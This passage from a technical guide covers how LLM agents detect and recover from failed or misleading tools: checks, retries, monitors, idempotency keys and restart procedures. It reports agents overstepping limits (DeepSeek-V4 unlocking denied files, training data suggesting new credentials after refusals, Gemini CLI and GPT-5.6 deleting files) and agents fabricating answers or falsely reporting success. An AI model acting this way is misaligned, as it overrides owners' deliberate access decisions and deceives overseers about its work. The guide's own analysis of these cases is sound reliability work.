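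The 79.6% detection rate may be optimistic, since the injected faults may have suited the kinds of rule the program could learn. When Panthi and Abdelfattah used faults based on a published list of real incidents, detection fell to about 46%. The rules caught 83% of the errors in structured values but only 22% of those in plausible text.

A check against earlier values rejects changes that the builder knows are too fast to be real. A cart covers at most 7.5 metres in five seconds, so the harness could reject any larger jump. This rule would not have caught the crashed position service, whose values never changed, and it could have prolonged the problem. Suppose cart 7 is at 40 metres when the engineer restarts the service at 10:20. The last reply, five seconds earlier, put the cart at 12 metres, so the harness rejects the correct position as an impossible jump. If it keeps comparing new readings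 with the 12 metres, it will reject all of them. To avoid this, the harness should calculate the permitted distance from the time the position was last measured, 10:00:00, not the time of the last reply. The cart could have driven 1,800 metres in those twenty minutes, so the new position is plausible.

### A correct altitude that the software rejected

A similar mistake destroyed the Hakuto-R Mission 1 lunar lander in April 2023, according to ispace (2023), the Japanese company that operated it. On its way to the landing site, the lander passed over a crater rim, a cliff about 3 kilometres high, and its sensor measured a sharp rise in altitude. The reading was correct, but a software filter rejected any measurement too far from the lander's own estimate, and the software ignored the sensor from then on.

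The lander slowed to less than 1 metre a second as planned, but its altitude estimate reached zero while it was still about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then probably fell.

ispace had included the filter to keep the lander stable if the altitude sensor broke. According to SpaceNews, the sensor was a laser rangefinder, and its readings had agreed with an altitude calculated from an inertial measurement unit before the lander reached the rim. An inertial unit measures only the vehicle's own movement, so it cannot register that the ground below has dropped away. The two sources disagreed because the terrain had changed, and the filter assumed that any large disagreement meant a broken rangefinder.

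A filter can allow for errors in its own estimate by checking whether the readings it rejects are consistent with one another. A working sensor over new terrain produces consistent readings, while a broken one may produce values that jump about. A long run of consistent rejected readings is therefore a reason to doubt the estimate, but it isn't proof, because some broken sensors are also consistent.

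The right limits for a plausibility check also depend on where the system operates. ispace changed its landing site after completing the critical design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. A warehouse that adds a ramp or faster carts also needs to revise the limits in its checks.

### Comparing two sources

Suppose each cart also calculates its position from the turning of its wheels. The harness can now compare two measurements, but it has to allow for ordinary errors in both. If each source has a standard error of 0.1 metres, about two thirds of its readings fall within 0.1 metres of the true position. When the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of:

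√(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.141 m

An alarm threshold of 0.5 metres is then 0.5 / 0.141 ≈ 3.5 standard deviations from zero. Two healthy sources differ by at least that much in about 4 of every 10,000 comparisons.

At this rate, twelve carts making one comparison a second each produce about 420 false alarms in 24 hours, from about 1.04 million comparisons. Raising the limit to 0.7 metres cuts this to less than one a day but makes small faults harder to detect. If one source is permanently off by 0.5 metres, a single comparison detects it half the time with the lower limit and about 8% of the time with the higher one. The change makes almost no difference to detecting the crashed position service, because a moving cart is already 1.5 metres from its last reported position after one second.

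The two readings must also come from the same moment. If one is 0.4 seconds older than the other, a moving cart has travelled 0.6 metres in between, and the lower limit sets off an alarm even though both sources are correct. The harness can use the measurement times to correct for the gap.

When two sources disagree, as the two sensors on the 737 MAX did, the agent can't tell from the disagreement alone which one is wrong. If the position service reports cart 7 at 12.0 metres and the cart's wheel readings give 19.4 metres, the agent should treat the position as unknown until it has other evidence.

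### Voting among three

A third source, such as a scanner that reads markers on the floor, can help resolve the disagreement. If it reports 19.6 metres, two sources agree within the limit and the position service is probably wrong. The harness can then use the median, the middle value, which is 19.4 metres. A single faulty source cannot move the median far, but here it would pull the average down to 17.0 metres.

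If each source is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, two or more are wrong at once about 0.03% of the time:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Shared causes can make the real figure much worse, as they can with backup radio links. A third identical inertial unit on Ariane 5, for example, would very likely have failed along with the other two. Three replies from the same database count as one source, and so do three services that read from the same cache. Two sources with a common fault can outvote a correct one.

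### Asking the same source again

Agents often have no second source, so they repeat the query or restart the task. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tested when this helps. Tao and Yin altered what tools returned in data-analysis tasks but left the underlying tables intact, so the right answer was still available. In one example, the tool gives the correct highest revenue, $450,000, but names the wrong store. A range check cannot catch this error because the amount is correct. The agent has to check the row that links the amount to a store.

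An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 89% of 118 tasks when only the first relevant result was altered. It succeeded on all of them when it redid each task from scratch and gave the second answer. Asking the second run to verify the first answer gave 90%, and adding a checklist of common errors gave 97%. These instructions therefore had no clear advantage over repeating the task.

The second attempt worked because the tool had returned to normal. In a controlled test, Tao and Yin ran the second attempt twice for each of 24 tasks and varied the data the agent received. With correct data, the agent got all 48 answers right when it started afresh and 47 when it reviewed its earlier work. When the data was wrong again, it got none right either way. Repeating a query is therefore a poor check for permanent faults, which dominated the public MCP bug reports.

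The time that checking adds varies widely. A full second attempt raised the average time per task from 17 to 36 seconds. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) reports a delay of 200 to 500 milliseconds for a set of narrower checks, which include repeating calculations and consulting other sources.

### A monitor that checks the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues combined several checks in a Monitor, which watches the agent and can object to its answer. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the four agents in the experiment. Once an error has appeared, the model reviews every step and may give advice up to five times, for example to stop repeating a call that will keep failing. The Monitor then examines the final answer in four stages, of which the first three are ordinary code:

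1. **Grounding.** The code picks out the main values in the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool output.
2. **Restating.** If the answer contains no value to check, the code asks the agent to state its result again.
3. **Recomputing.** For a sum, average or count, the code repeats the calculation on the rows the agent retrieved and objects if the results differ. This happens before any grounding objection, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
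4. **Drift.** A language model judges whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

An objection gives the agent one chance to revise its answer but does not block it, so a mistaken objection need not do lasting harm. Kaynar and colleagues switched to checking answers with code because an early version, which asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, often objected to correct answers. Of that version's 118 objections, 46 concerned wrong answers and 39 concerned correct ones.

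| Result | No Monitor | Monitor without drift check | Full Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |
| Fabricated, with partial data | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

The weakest agents improved the most. The share of correct answers rose from 19% to 39% for the smaller Llama model and from 33% to 55% for the larger one. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its share of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. Some of the Monitor's objections were wrong because the recomputing stage misinterpreted tasks that asked for a derived figure, such as a total converted into another unit.

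It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from checking answers, because the experiment did not test the step-by-step advice alone, and advice from a stronger model could help an agent in other ways. The advice also accounts for most of the extra model calls, which averaged 6.4 per run, while the agent itself took 11 steps.

### Why truncated data gets through

The Monitor did the least against partial data because it engages after an error, and a truncated result does not produce one. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault.

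Even a Monitor that checked every answer would have passed the incorrect revenue figure of $32,000, because that total matches the four rows the agent received and answers the right question.

One remedy is a control total, a sum that the database calculates over the whole table and sends with the rows. The recomputing stage would then compare 32,000 with 48,750 and find the gap. This works only if the truncation happens after the database calculates the total.

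An agent can also notice missing data if it knows how much to expect. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) describe an agent that asked a tool to solve x² − 11x + 24 = 0 and received only the solution 8. The agent reasoned that a quadratic equation usually has two solutions, factored the expression itself and found the other one, 3. An agent can't check a sales table this way, because no similar rule determines how many rows it should have.

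### Telling the agent to be careful

The easiest remedy is to add a warning to the prompt, and early results were encouraging. In *Tools Fail* (2024), Sun, Min and colleagues gave models 300 arithmetic problems along with wrong answers from a broken calculator. Telling the models that the tool could be wrong and that they should verify its output raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step, and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%. When models only had to accept or reject a result, such warnings also made the smaller ones reject many correct results. All the models were much worse at spotting errors in answers above a million.

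Kraishan got a different result in 2026 with agents working on longer tasks. When the prompt told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, they detected 59.6% of the plausible wrong values, compared with 60.6% without that instruction. Kraishan suggests that the results may differ because Sun and colleagues' models judged a single output on request and did not have to keep a plan going at the same time. The problems also differed. A model can often redo a short sum without a tool, but it cannot work out a hotel's price that way.

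Kaynar and colleagues got more mixed results when they told their agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Overall fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, with almost no loss of correct answers. The improvement was largest for explicit errors such as denied permissions, where the rate fell from 15% to 6%. With partial data the rate rose from 38% to 40%, because an agent that treats its data as complete does not identify its answer as invented.

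An instruction to check work may depend on when the agent receives it and whether the agent can ignore it. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi gave two Claude models 31 mathematics problems and corrupted at most one tool result in each. Without any check, Haiku 4.5 answered 72.4% of the corrupted problems correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 81.5%. When the harness blocked every first answer and asked the agent to check its work before submitting again, both models reached 100%. With an optional checking tool, they scored only 79% to 85%, largely because they seldom used it. In one version they called it in only 7 of 54 runs.

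These problems were easy enough to solve without the tool, and the fault disappeared after one call. In 11 of the 55 runs with the required check, the agent got the correct value by repeating the call, which would not work if the fault were permanent. The check also led each model to treat a correct result as unreliable in one of 31 fault-free runs.

Rejecting a wrong value improves the answer only if the agent has something better to use. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that received correct search results, no results or consistently misleading ones. On questions that required combining several facts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 out of 100 with correct results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with misleading ones. An agent that recognised every misleading result and answered from memory would therefore do much better than one that believed them, but only about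 half as well as one with a working search tool. Prompts that encouraged scepticism brought modest gains, and comparing the results of repeated searches often led the agent back to the answer it would have given without searching.

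## Choosing a fallback for a failed tool

A fallback is what a system does instead when an interface fails. When a tool fails, an agent can retry the call, use another source, use the last known value until it expires, do a reduced version of the task, ask a person, or stop and report the failure. The best choice depends mainly on how long the fault is likely to last and what else the agent may use.

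### Matching the action to the fault

The kind of error is a clue to how long a fault will last. The table below draws on the recovery rules that Kaynar and colleagues wrote for their Monitor and those that Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) compiled in *PALADIN* to train agents.

| Kind of fault | First action | Next action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout, overload or locked table | Retry after a growing delay | Use another source, or the last value until it expires | These faults often clear within seconds |
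| Invalid request | Correct the request | Stop and say so | The same request would fail again |
| Item not found | Look up the correct name | Stop and say so | A wrong name is a common cause |
| Partial or malformed data | Retry once | Use another source, or treat the value as unknown | A permanent fault will damage the next reply too |
| Tool withdrawn or down for hours | Use another source | Do a reduced task | Retries only add delay |
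| Permission denied | Ask whoever controls the access | Stop and say so | A retry can't change a permission, and someone may have set it on purpose |

The agent can fall back to a reduced task, doing only the part that doesn't need the failed tool. If the stock database is down, the warehouse agent can finish the orders already in its notes and accept no new ones. It must tell the user what it has left out, because otherwise the user will assume the whole job is done. Kaynar and colleagues list unreported changes of task among the known failure patterns, in which the recovery plan answers a different question from the one the user asked.

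A person may know things the agent cannot find out, for example that the database is down for maintenance until noon. But the warehouse's operator usually takes up to two minutes to answer, and a moving cart can travel 180 metres in that time. So the agent should ask only about decisions that can wait, and it needs a default in case nobody replies.

If the agent stops, the task goes unfinished, but the user can still look for the data elsewhere. Kaynar and colleagues told their Monitor that honestly reporting the failure is the correct outcome when there is no alternative. They also told it to watch for agents that give up after one error without looking for an alternative.

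### Retries with growing, random delays

In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, each retry of a brief fault had a 50% chance of success, so three retries would clear 87.5% of brief faults (1 − 0.5³) and no permanent ones. The agents answered correctly in only 55% to 60% of the runs with these faults. They may have missed some easy recoveries, though they would also have failed some of these tasks without a fault.

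Retrying helps more when more of a tool's faults are brief. Three retries clear about 79% of faults if 90% are brief, but only about 9% if 10% are brief. The MCP bug reports probably overstate the share of permanent faults, so a builder's own logs are a better source for these percentages.

Real faults last for some time, so the delays between retries matter as much as their number. If a table stays locked for two seconds, three retries within a tenth of a second would all fail. Harnesses therefore often use exponential backoff, which doubles the delay each time. Delays of 1, 2 and 4 seconds cover a fault that lasts up to seven seconds, and the short first delay wastes little time on a fault that clears at once. If the server specifies a wait time, as many overloaded services do, Vuddanti and colleagues recommend using that instead.

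The delays should also include a random part, called jitter. If 100 agents lose the same database at the same moment and use fixed delays, all 100 retry together after one second, again two seconds later and again four seconds after that. If each agent instead picks a random delay of up to four seconds for its last retry, the database receives about 25 requests a second instead of 100 at once.

Retries delay the discovery of a permanent fault. With a 6-second timeout, four attempts and the three delays between them take 31 seconds, during which a cart can travel 46 metres. Calls the agent needs to make decisions about a moving cart should have fewer retries or none. Automatic retries are also safest for calls that only read data, because an order that timed out may already have taken effect.

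### How retries multiply

Retries in nested services multiply, as in the earlier example of the login service. If the harness, the tool server and the database's software library each make up to four attempts, one request from the model can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts while the database is down. If the model reads the error and repeats the call until it has made four calls, the total would be 256 attempts.

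The extra traffic from retries can keep a service down after the original fault has gone. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* defines a cascading failure as one that grows over time through positive feedback. Suppose a database can handle 100 queries a second and normally receives 80. During an outage, four attempts per query raise the traffic to 320 a second, so the database may fail again as soon as it restarts. In a long outage, longer delays between attempts don't reduce this rate, because every new query still leads to four attempts.

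The simplest remedy is to let only one layer retry and have the others pass on the error. The error message should also include the number of failed attempts, so that the model is less likely to repeat the call.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a piece of software that stops sending calls to a tool after repeated failures. The name comes from the electrical device, so "closed" means that calls get through. The thresholds in this table are examples:

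| State | What happens to a call | When the state changes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | The harness sends it to the tool | Five failures in a row open the breaker |
| Open | The harness returns an error at once, without contacting the tool | After 30 seconds, the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | The harness sends one test call and rejects the rest | A success closes the breaker, and a failure opens it for another 30 seconds |

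An open breaker immediately reports that the database is unavailable, so the model can choose another action instead of waiting 31 seconds for each request. It also gives the database time to recover.

Counting consecutive failures is a slow way to detect an intermittent fault. If a tool fails half its calls at random, it takes 62 calls on average to get five failures in a row. The harness will usually react sooner if it also opens the circuit breaker when at least half of the last 20 calls have failed.

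The builder must also decide which failures count toward opening the breaker. Timeouts and server errors should count, but invalid requests should not, because a model that makes five spelling mistakes would otherwise lose access to a healthy database. A reply with wrong content counts only if another check detects the error. The warehouse's crashed position service replied promptly every time, so its breaker would have stayed closed unless the harness counted old positions as failures. An open breaker must never block an order to stop a cart.

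### How long a last-known value stays usable

An old value is safe for a decision as long as the true value cannot have changed enough to make that decision wrong. This gives each value a lifetime:

lifetime = margin / fastest possible rate of change

The warehouse had 300 pallets at the 09:20 stock count, and its twelve carts can remove at most 4.8 pallets a minute in total. A promise of 200 pallets leaves a margin of 100, so the agent can rely on the count for about 21 minutes. For a promise of 100 pallets, it can rely on the count for about 42 minutes.

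A moving cart's position goes out of date much faster. If the agent can tolerate an error of 3 metres, the position is usable for only two seconds, which is less than one pass through the agent loop. A parked cart's position stays valid until someone orders the cart to move, if nothing else can move it.

Some values have no useful lifetime because they can change completely at any moment. A camera image of an empty aisle does not show that the aisle is still empty a minute later. A value's lifetime starts when the value is measured, and when it ends, the harness should replace the value with null.

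### Finding a substitute tool

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested how well agents find another route. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. The researchers listed the valid sequences of tool calls for each task in advance and injected faults at chosen points. An agent recovered if it retried a brief fault, switched to a valid alternative, or stopped when there was none. With a prompt that warned them about tool failures, nine models had these average recovery rates:

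| | Brief fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong content | 28% | 18% |

Even when the error was explicit, the models recovered from fewer than half of the permanent faults. The best model on these faults, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, recovered from 53%. Agents did best on tasks that offered a direct substitute for the failed tool. They did worse when they had to replace several steps at once and on tasks with only one route, where the right response to a permanent fault is to stop.

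The warning in the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate under faults from 22% to 42%, still far below its 77% without faults. Larger models were not much better at recovering. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point gain in success without faults but only a 4.9-point gain in recovery.

The harness can make the search for a fallback easier by naming substitute tools. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested this on ToolMaze, taking the substitutes from the benchmark's public tool descriptions. Adding the list to a warning raised task completion by 11.4 points. After a warning, agents switched to a listed tool 49% of the time, called another tool 34% of the time and repeated the same call 14% of the time.

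### Training agents to recover

Vuddanti and colleagues trained models on more than 50,000 records of agents at work, of which about 80% contained a failure and a recovery. Their method, PALADIN, also compares each new error with a list of at least 55 known failures and applies the recovery action for the closest match. These are the results for agents based on the model Gemma-3-12B:

| Agent | Failures recovered | Failures followed by a false claim of success |
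|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 23.8% | 71.0% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 32.8% | 31.6% |
| Critic that picks from ready-made recovery actions | 76.3% | 26.7% |
| PALADIN | 89.7% | 17.5% |

Training on successful runs barely improved recovery, probably because the agent never saw a failure. The list of recovery actions seems to matter at least as much as the training. Without the list, PALADIN's recovery rate fell to 61.4%. The critic, a second model that checked each call and chose an action from a similar list, had a higher rate. A builder who cannot retrain a model may therefore get much of the benefit by attaching a suggested action to each error message. PALADIN needed about 3.2 steps per task, compared with 2.1 for the untrained agent.

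These figures need independent confirmation. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries in the training data, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the trained agents may have scored well partly because they recovered the way GPT-5 would. Vuddanti and colleagues also report that the method works on unfamiliar errors, but the recovery rates for those errors match the main results to one decimal place, so it is unclear whether the rates come from a separate test.

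### Fixed rules or the model's judgement

Fixed rules in the harness are fast and predictable. A builder can test them in advance, and they still work when the model provider is down, but they cover only the failures that someone foresaw. A model can find other fallbacks, such as estimating a missing stock count from camera images. However, it takes five seconds per decision in the warehouse and may choose a different one the next time.

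Panthi and Abdelfattah had fixed code issue the warnings and let the model choose what to do. They compared this with having a second model review each tool call before it ran. The fixed code raised task completion by 15 points over no help and added 7% to the cost, while the reviewer raised it by about 4 points and multiplied the cost by six. The reviewer was adapted from another team's design, so a better-tuned one might do better.

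The approach could still mislead the model. False warnings appeared in 14 of 114 pairs of fault-free runs. Five tasks succeeded only with the warnings on, and five only with them off.

For the warehouse, it makes sense for the harness to handle everything that depends on timing, including retries, circuit breakers, expiry and emergency stops, and for the model to choose among the approved substitutes and reduced tasks. Iannillo and colleagues found that agent frameworks differ in what they do after a failure, so a builder who leaves these choices to the framework should check its defaults.

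### When a fallback oversteps

A model that finds its own workaround for a failure may use one that nobody wanted. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on denied permissions rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, because it could make locked files readable.

This can reasonably be called useful repair. On Unix-like systems, only a file's owner or an administrator can normally change its permissions, so the operating system had already given the agent that power. Permissions are often wrong by accident, for example after someone copies files between computers. An engineer who owned the file would probably fix them without asking.

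But the agent gets the same error message whether the lock is an accident or protects something, such as salary records. An agent may be able to change a permission without having the authority to do so. The change also remains after the task ends, so other programs may be able to read the file. The experiment could not measure such harm, because the researchers had locked the files to simulate faults and none of the files needed protecting. The 81.9% therefore measures how well DeepSeek-V4 gets past a barrier, but not whether it can tell when it should. To test that, researchers would have to mix accidental locks with deliberate ones and count it as a failure whenever the agent opened a deliberate one.

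Other work on recovery has the same problem. In ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues count a switch to another tool as a recovery from any permanent fault, including "access forbidden", "account suspended" and "unavailable for legal reasons". In their error catalogue, Vuddanti and colleagues advise the agent to stop and report when it lacks permission, but a longer example in their training material suggests generating new credentials if refusals continue. An agent that learned from this example could undo someone's deliberate revocation of the old ones.

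Unlike a timeout, a refusal may reflect someone's decision, so an agent should treat it as deliberate until someone with authority over the resource says otherwise. One reasonable exception is a refusal involving a file the agent created during the same task.

### What authorisation a fallback needs

The authorisation should depend on what the fallback changes and who it affects:

| Fallback | Authorisation |
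|---|---|
| Repeat a read, or use a value the agent already holds | None beyond the original task |
| Read the same data from a backup | Existing permission to use that backup for this task |
| Use a paid or outside service | Approval of the cost and of any data the agent sends |
| Change a permission, password or setting | Approval of that specific change by whoever controls the resource |

The user who assigned the task may not be the right person to approve a fallback. A warehouse customer can accept a late delivery but cannot give the agent access to another customer's stock records. An approval should specify the action, the resource and an end date. Silence does not count as approval. The harness should enforce these limits by blocking unapproved actions, because a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. The harness should also log each change and, where possible, reverse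 it after the task.

For some fallbacks, the agent cannot wait two minutes for the operator. The builder needs to get these approved while every tool still works and the people who control the resources have time to consider the request.

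## Recovering state when an action's outcome is unknown

Repeating a read does no harm, but repeating an action may carry it out twice. Suppose the warehouse agent orders cart 7 to load two pallets and the order tool doesn't reply before the timeout. Either the order never reached the tool, or the tool carried it out and the reply got lost. The agent can't tell which happened. If it repeats an order that went through, the cart loads four pallets, but if it doesn't repeat one that got lost, the cart loads none.

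Suppose the agent sends 1,000 orders a day and ten time out with their outcome unknown, though the tool carried out four of them. Retrying all ten produces four duplicates, while retrying none loses six orders. Retrying is therefore better only if a duplicate costs less than 1.5 times as much as a lost order (6 / 4). A duplicate order for a pallet may meet that condition, but a duplicate payment probably doesn't.

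Some actions are safe to repeat as they are. Telling a cart twice to stop has the same effect as telling it once, a property engineers call idempotence. A builder can sometimes make an action idempotent by rewording it, for example from "load two more pallets" to "load until the cart holds two". A condition on the action can also block a repeat. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) dropped or delayed the replies to three kinds of action. Simple agent software duplicated every alert and ticket update but no status changes, because the receiving system accepted a status change only if the case still had its earlier status.

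### Idempotency keys

For other actions, the harness can attach an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiver recognise a repeated request:

1. The harness creates a unique key for the intended action, such as "order-0788", and saves it.
2. It sends the order with the key.
3. The order tool carries out the order and stores the key with the result.
4. If no reply arrives, the harness sends the same order again with the same key.
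5. If the tool already has the key, it returns the stored result without moving anything. Otherwise it carries out the order.

The harness can now resend all ten unknown orders. The tool carries out the six that got lost and ignores the four repeats.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested idempotency keys in LIMBO, a set of six simulated services such as billing and email. When every service accepted keys, agents attached them in 98% of the runs with a fault, and the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or made up a new one for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the original. It is therefore safer for the harness to create one key for each intended action and reuse it on every attempt.

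Keys don't work if the receiver ignores them or deletes them before the retry arrives, and many services don't accept them at all. In LIMBO's standard version, only two of the eleven kinds of action that are unsafe to repeat accept a key, and Li suspects that many real services do worse. Without keys, automatic retries by software below the model lowered the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. MCP lets a server label a tool as idempotent, but the label is only an advisory hint, so Li proposes a standard parameter for keys.

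### Reading back the result

If a service accepts no key, the agent can check the system that holds the official record. In the warehouse, that is the order tool's list of accepted orders, not the agent's notes or a cached copy. If the order is on the list, the agent moves on, and if not, it sends the order again.

Strong models already handle lost replies well. In Li's main comparison, the six strongest models caused a duplicate in 0.5% of runs when only the reply was lost, compared with 18% for two weaker ones. When a request had timed out but was still on its way, the strongest models caused a duplicate in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again before the first one arrived.

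Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. Suppose an agent sends an order at 10:00:00 and gets no reply, either because the network dropped the order or because it won't deliver it until 10:01:30. Until then, the order list is the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell which happened. If it resends after one minute, it recovers a dropped order but duplicates a delayed one. A longer wait helps only if the delay is shorter than the wait. If one of the six missing orders in the earlier example is merely delayed, checking and resending still produces one duplicate.

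Waiting works when the longest possible delay is short and known. Li tested this with a fixed delay of 90 seconds and with delays that varied from 40 seconds to two hours:

| Policy | All actions exactly once, fixed delay | All actions exactly once, varying delay | Average time per run, varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
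| Wait an hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Harness attaches keys, which every service accepts | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

The times are simulated, and the percentages for varying delays depend on the range that Li chose. A builder would need measurements from the real service to pick a waiting time.

Checking a source that lags behind can be worse than having no source to check. Agents duplicated 28% to 31% of the unsafe actions they could check, but only 13% of those they could not, because they usually asked a human operator when they had no way to check. Checking also doesn't help when the network delivers one request twice, because the agent receives a normal confirmation and has no reason to check.

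In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. A personal blog post, tianpan.co's *Silent Success*, recommends logging the agent's claim separately from the tool's structured response and alerting when they differ. This would catch a failed action that the agent reported as successful. It would miss a duplicate if the tool confirmed the second request normally, so the log also needs a count of the actions carried out at the receiving end.

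### The folder that Gemini CLI did not create

A read-back can also catch an action that failed although the agent believes it succeeded. In July 2025 a user named Anuraag Gupta reported that Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, had destroyed his files. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) retells his analysis:

1. He asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new subfolder.
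2. The agent could not rename a folder it was inside, so it planned to create a new folder and move the files there.
3. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder. The command failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed.
4. It moved the files one by one to the folder's path. When no such folder exists, the Windows move command gives the file that name instead.
5. Each file took the same name and overwrote the one before it, so only the last file survived.

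With three files, A, B and C, the first move renames A to "project". The second overwrites that file with B, and the third overwrites it with C. The agent later failed to reverse the moves because it looked for the files in a folder that had never existed.

The agent could have prevented this by checking, after `mkdir` and before the first move, that the destination was an existing folder. Even a check after the first move would have saved every file, because that move only renamed one. The harness could enforce this with a move tool that rejects any destination that isn't an existing folder, so that protecting the files doesn't depend on the model running the check.

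The evidence for this sequence comes mainly from the user. AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* describes the events as reported and alleged, and ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers* notes that the user's original GitHub post is no longer online. A Mashable report, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, includes the agent's statement that `mkdir` "likely failed silently". This was the model's guess after the event, and it does not settle whether the command returned an error that the agent overlooked. Google had not responded to Mashable by publication.

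A similar mistake occurred a year later. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports of GPT-5.6 deleting files while running in Codex. Most often, the model had tried to point HOME, the setting that holds the path of the user's main folder, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the main folder by mistake. The model usually had full access to the computer, with no sandbox to limit what it could change. Reading the path back before the deletion would have shown which folder the model was about to delete.

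### Writing down the intention

The harness may crash between sending an order and recording the reply. If it writes its records only after acting, it will have no record of the order when it restarts. With an intention log, the harness saves the key, the details and the status "intended" in permanent storage before each action, then changes the status to "done" when the result arrives. After a crash, the entries still marked "intended" are the ones to investigate.

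Xu tested a log together with keys and reconciliation, which means asking the receiving system after a crash what it did. The experiment had 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, built from 24 invented cases:

- With every part in place, the software recovered in all 300 of the runs that tested recovery with and without the log.
- Without the log and its related functions, it recovered in 200 of 300. In a separate comparison, the receiving system had carried out an action in all 170 runs, but the software had no record that it was finished.
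- With the log and keys but no reconciliation, the outcome stayed unknown after all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, even though no action happened twice.

Keys therefore prevent a repeated request from doing damage, but the agent still has to find out what happened, either by reading back the result or by resending the request and getting the stored answer.

These safeguards slow the software down. On Linux, the full version handled 42 actions a second, compared with 319 for the simplest version. This would hardly affect the warehouse agent, which takes five seconds for each pass through its loop. Failures in the log's own storage are a more serious problem. Xu's software did not mark an action as done without saved evidence, and when Xu injected faults into the saving process, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and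 Xu built both the software and the system that received its actions.

### Checkpoints and undo steps

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state from which the harness can restart. Restoring it resets the agent's state but does not undo actions already taken. If the harness saves a checkpoint at 10:00, sends an order at 10:02 and crashes at 10:03, the restored state has no record of the order. The intention log should therefore be stored separately, so that restoring a checkpoint does not erase recent log entries.

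*ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found that none ensured that a tool call took effect exactly once. Users of LangGraph, a framework for agent workflows, had reported at least eight such problems, including tools that ran again when a workflow resumed. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) offers a machine-checked contract for how agent frameworks should save, interrupt and resume a task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares systems built for recovery, including ACRFence, which logs irreversible effects, and AgentRewind, which restores the agent's context and working environment together. None of the systems compared removes the need to check what outside services have already done.

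When a task stops halfway, the agent may have to reverse the finished part. Suppose it reserves two pallets and then fails to book a lorry. The builder can prepare an undo step for each action, such as cancelling the reservation, and have the harness run these steps in reverse order.

Undo steps have limits. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so the agent should take them last. A refund returns the money, but the customer has still paid twice for a while. The undo step may itself time out, so it needs a key too. If the original order request is delayed, a cancellation can arrive first and return success because there is nothing to cancel yet. The undo step must also identify the exact action it reverses, because an agent correcting a double charge could otherwise refund the charge the customer owed.

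### When the agent loses its own record

If the memory store returns an empty list of open orders after a restart, there may be no open orders, or the store may have lost its contents. To tell these cases apart, the harness can start each shift by saving a marker that nothing ever deletes. If the marker is missing from the store, the agent should treat its memory as lost.

When the harness compacts a long conversation, the summary might keep "ordered two pallets for customer B" but drop the order number and the fact that no confirmation arrived. The harness should keep the list of open orders outside the conversation and add it back to the prompt after every compaction.

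A hand-over between agents can lose the fact that an action's outcome is unknown. Suppose one agent passes on an order's cart, bay and number of pallets but leaves out its status, "sent, not confirmed". The second agent then treats the order as new and sends it again. The harness can prevent this by rejecting any hand-over without a status, while accepting "unknown" as a valid status.

Fortune (2026) reported that a user named Grigorev had let an AI agent make and carry out changes from start to finish. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation had a wrong record of what was real and what was safe to delete. It was supposed to remove duplicates, but it erased the whole production system. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS.

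### A restart procedure

An agent that has lost part of its record should rebuild its state from the world before it acts. In the warehouse, the harness could do this in seven steps:

1. Block every new action except orders to stop, and stop the moving carts where that is safe.
2. Check that the sources work, using the time of measurement on each position and the marker in the memory store.
3. Wait for the longest known delivery delay, so that late orders can arrive.
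4. Read the carts' positions and loads, the stock counts and the order tool's list.
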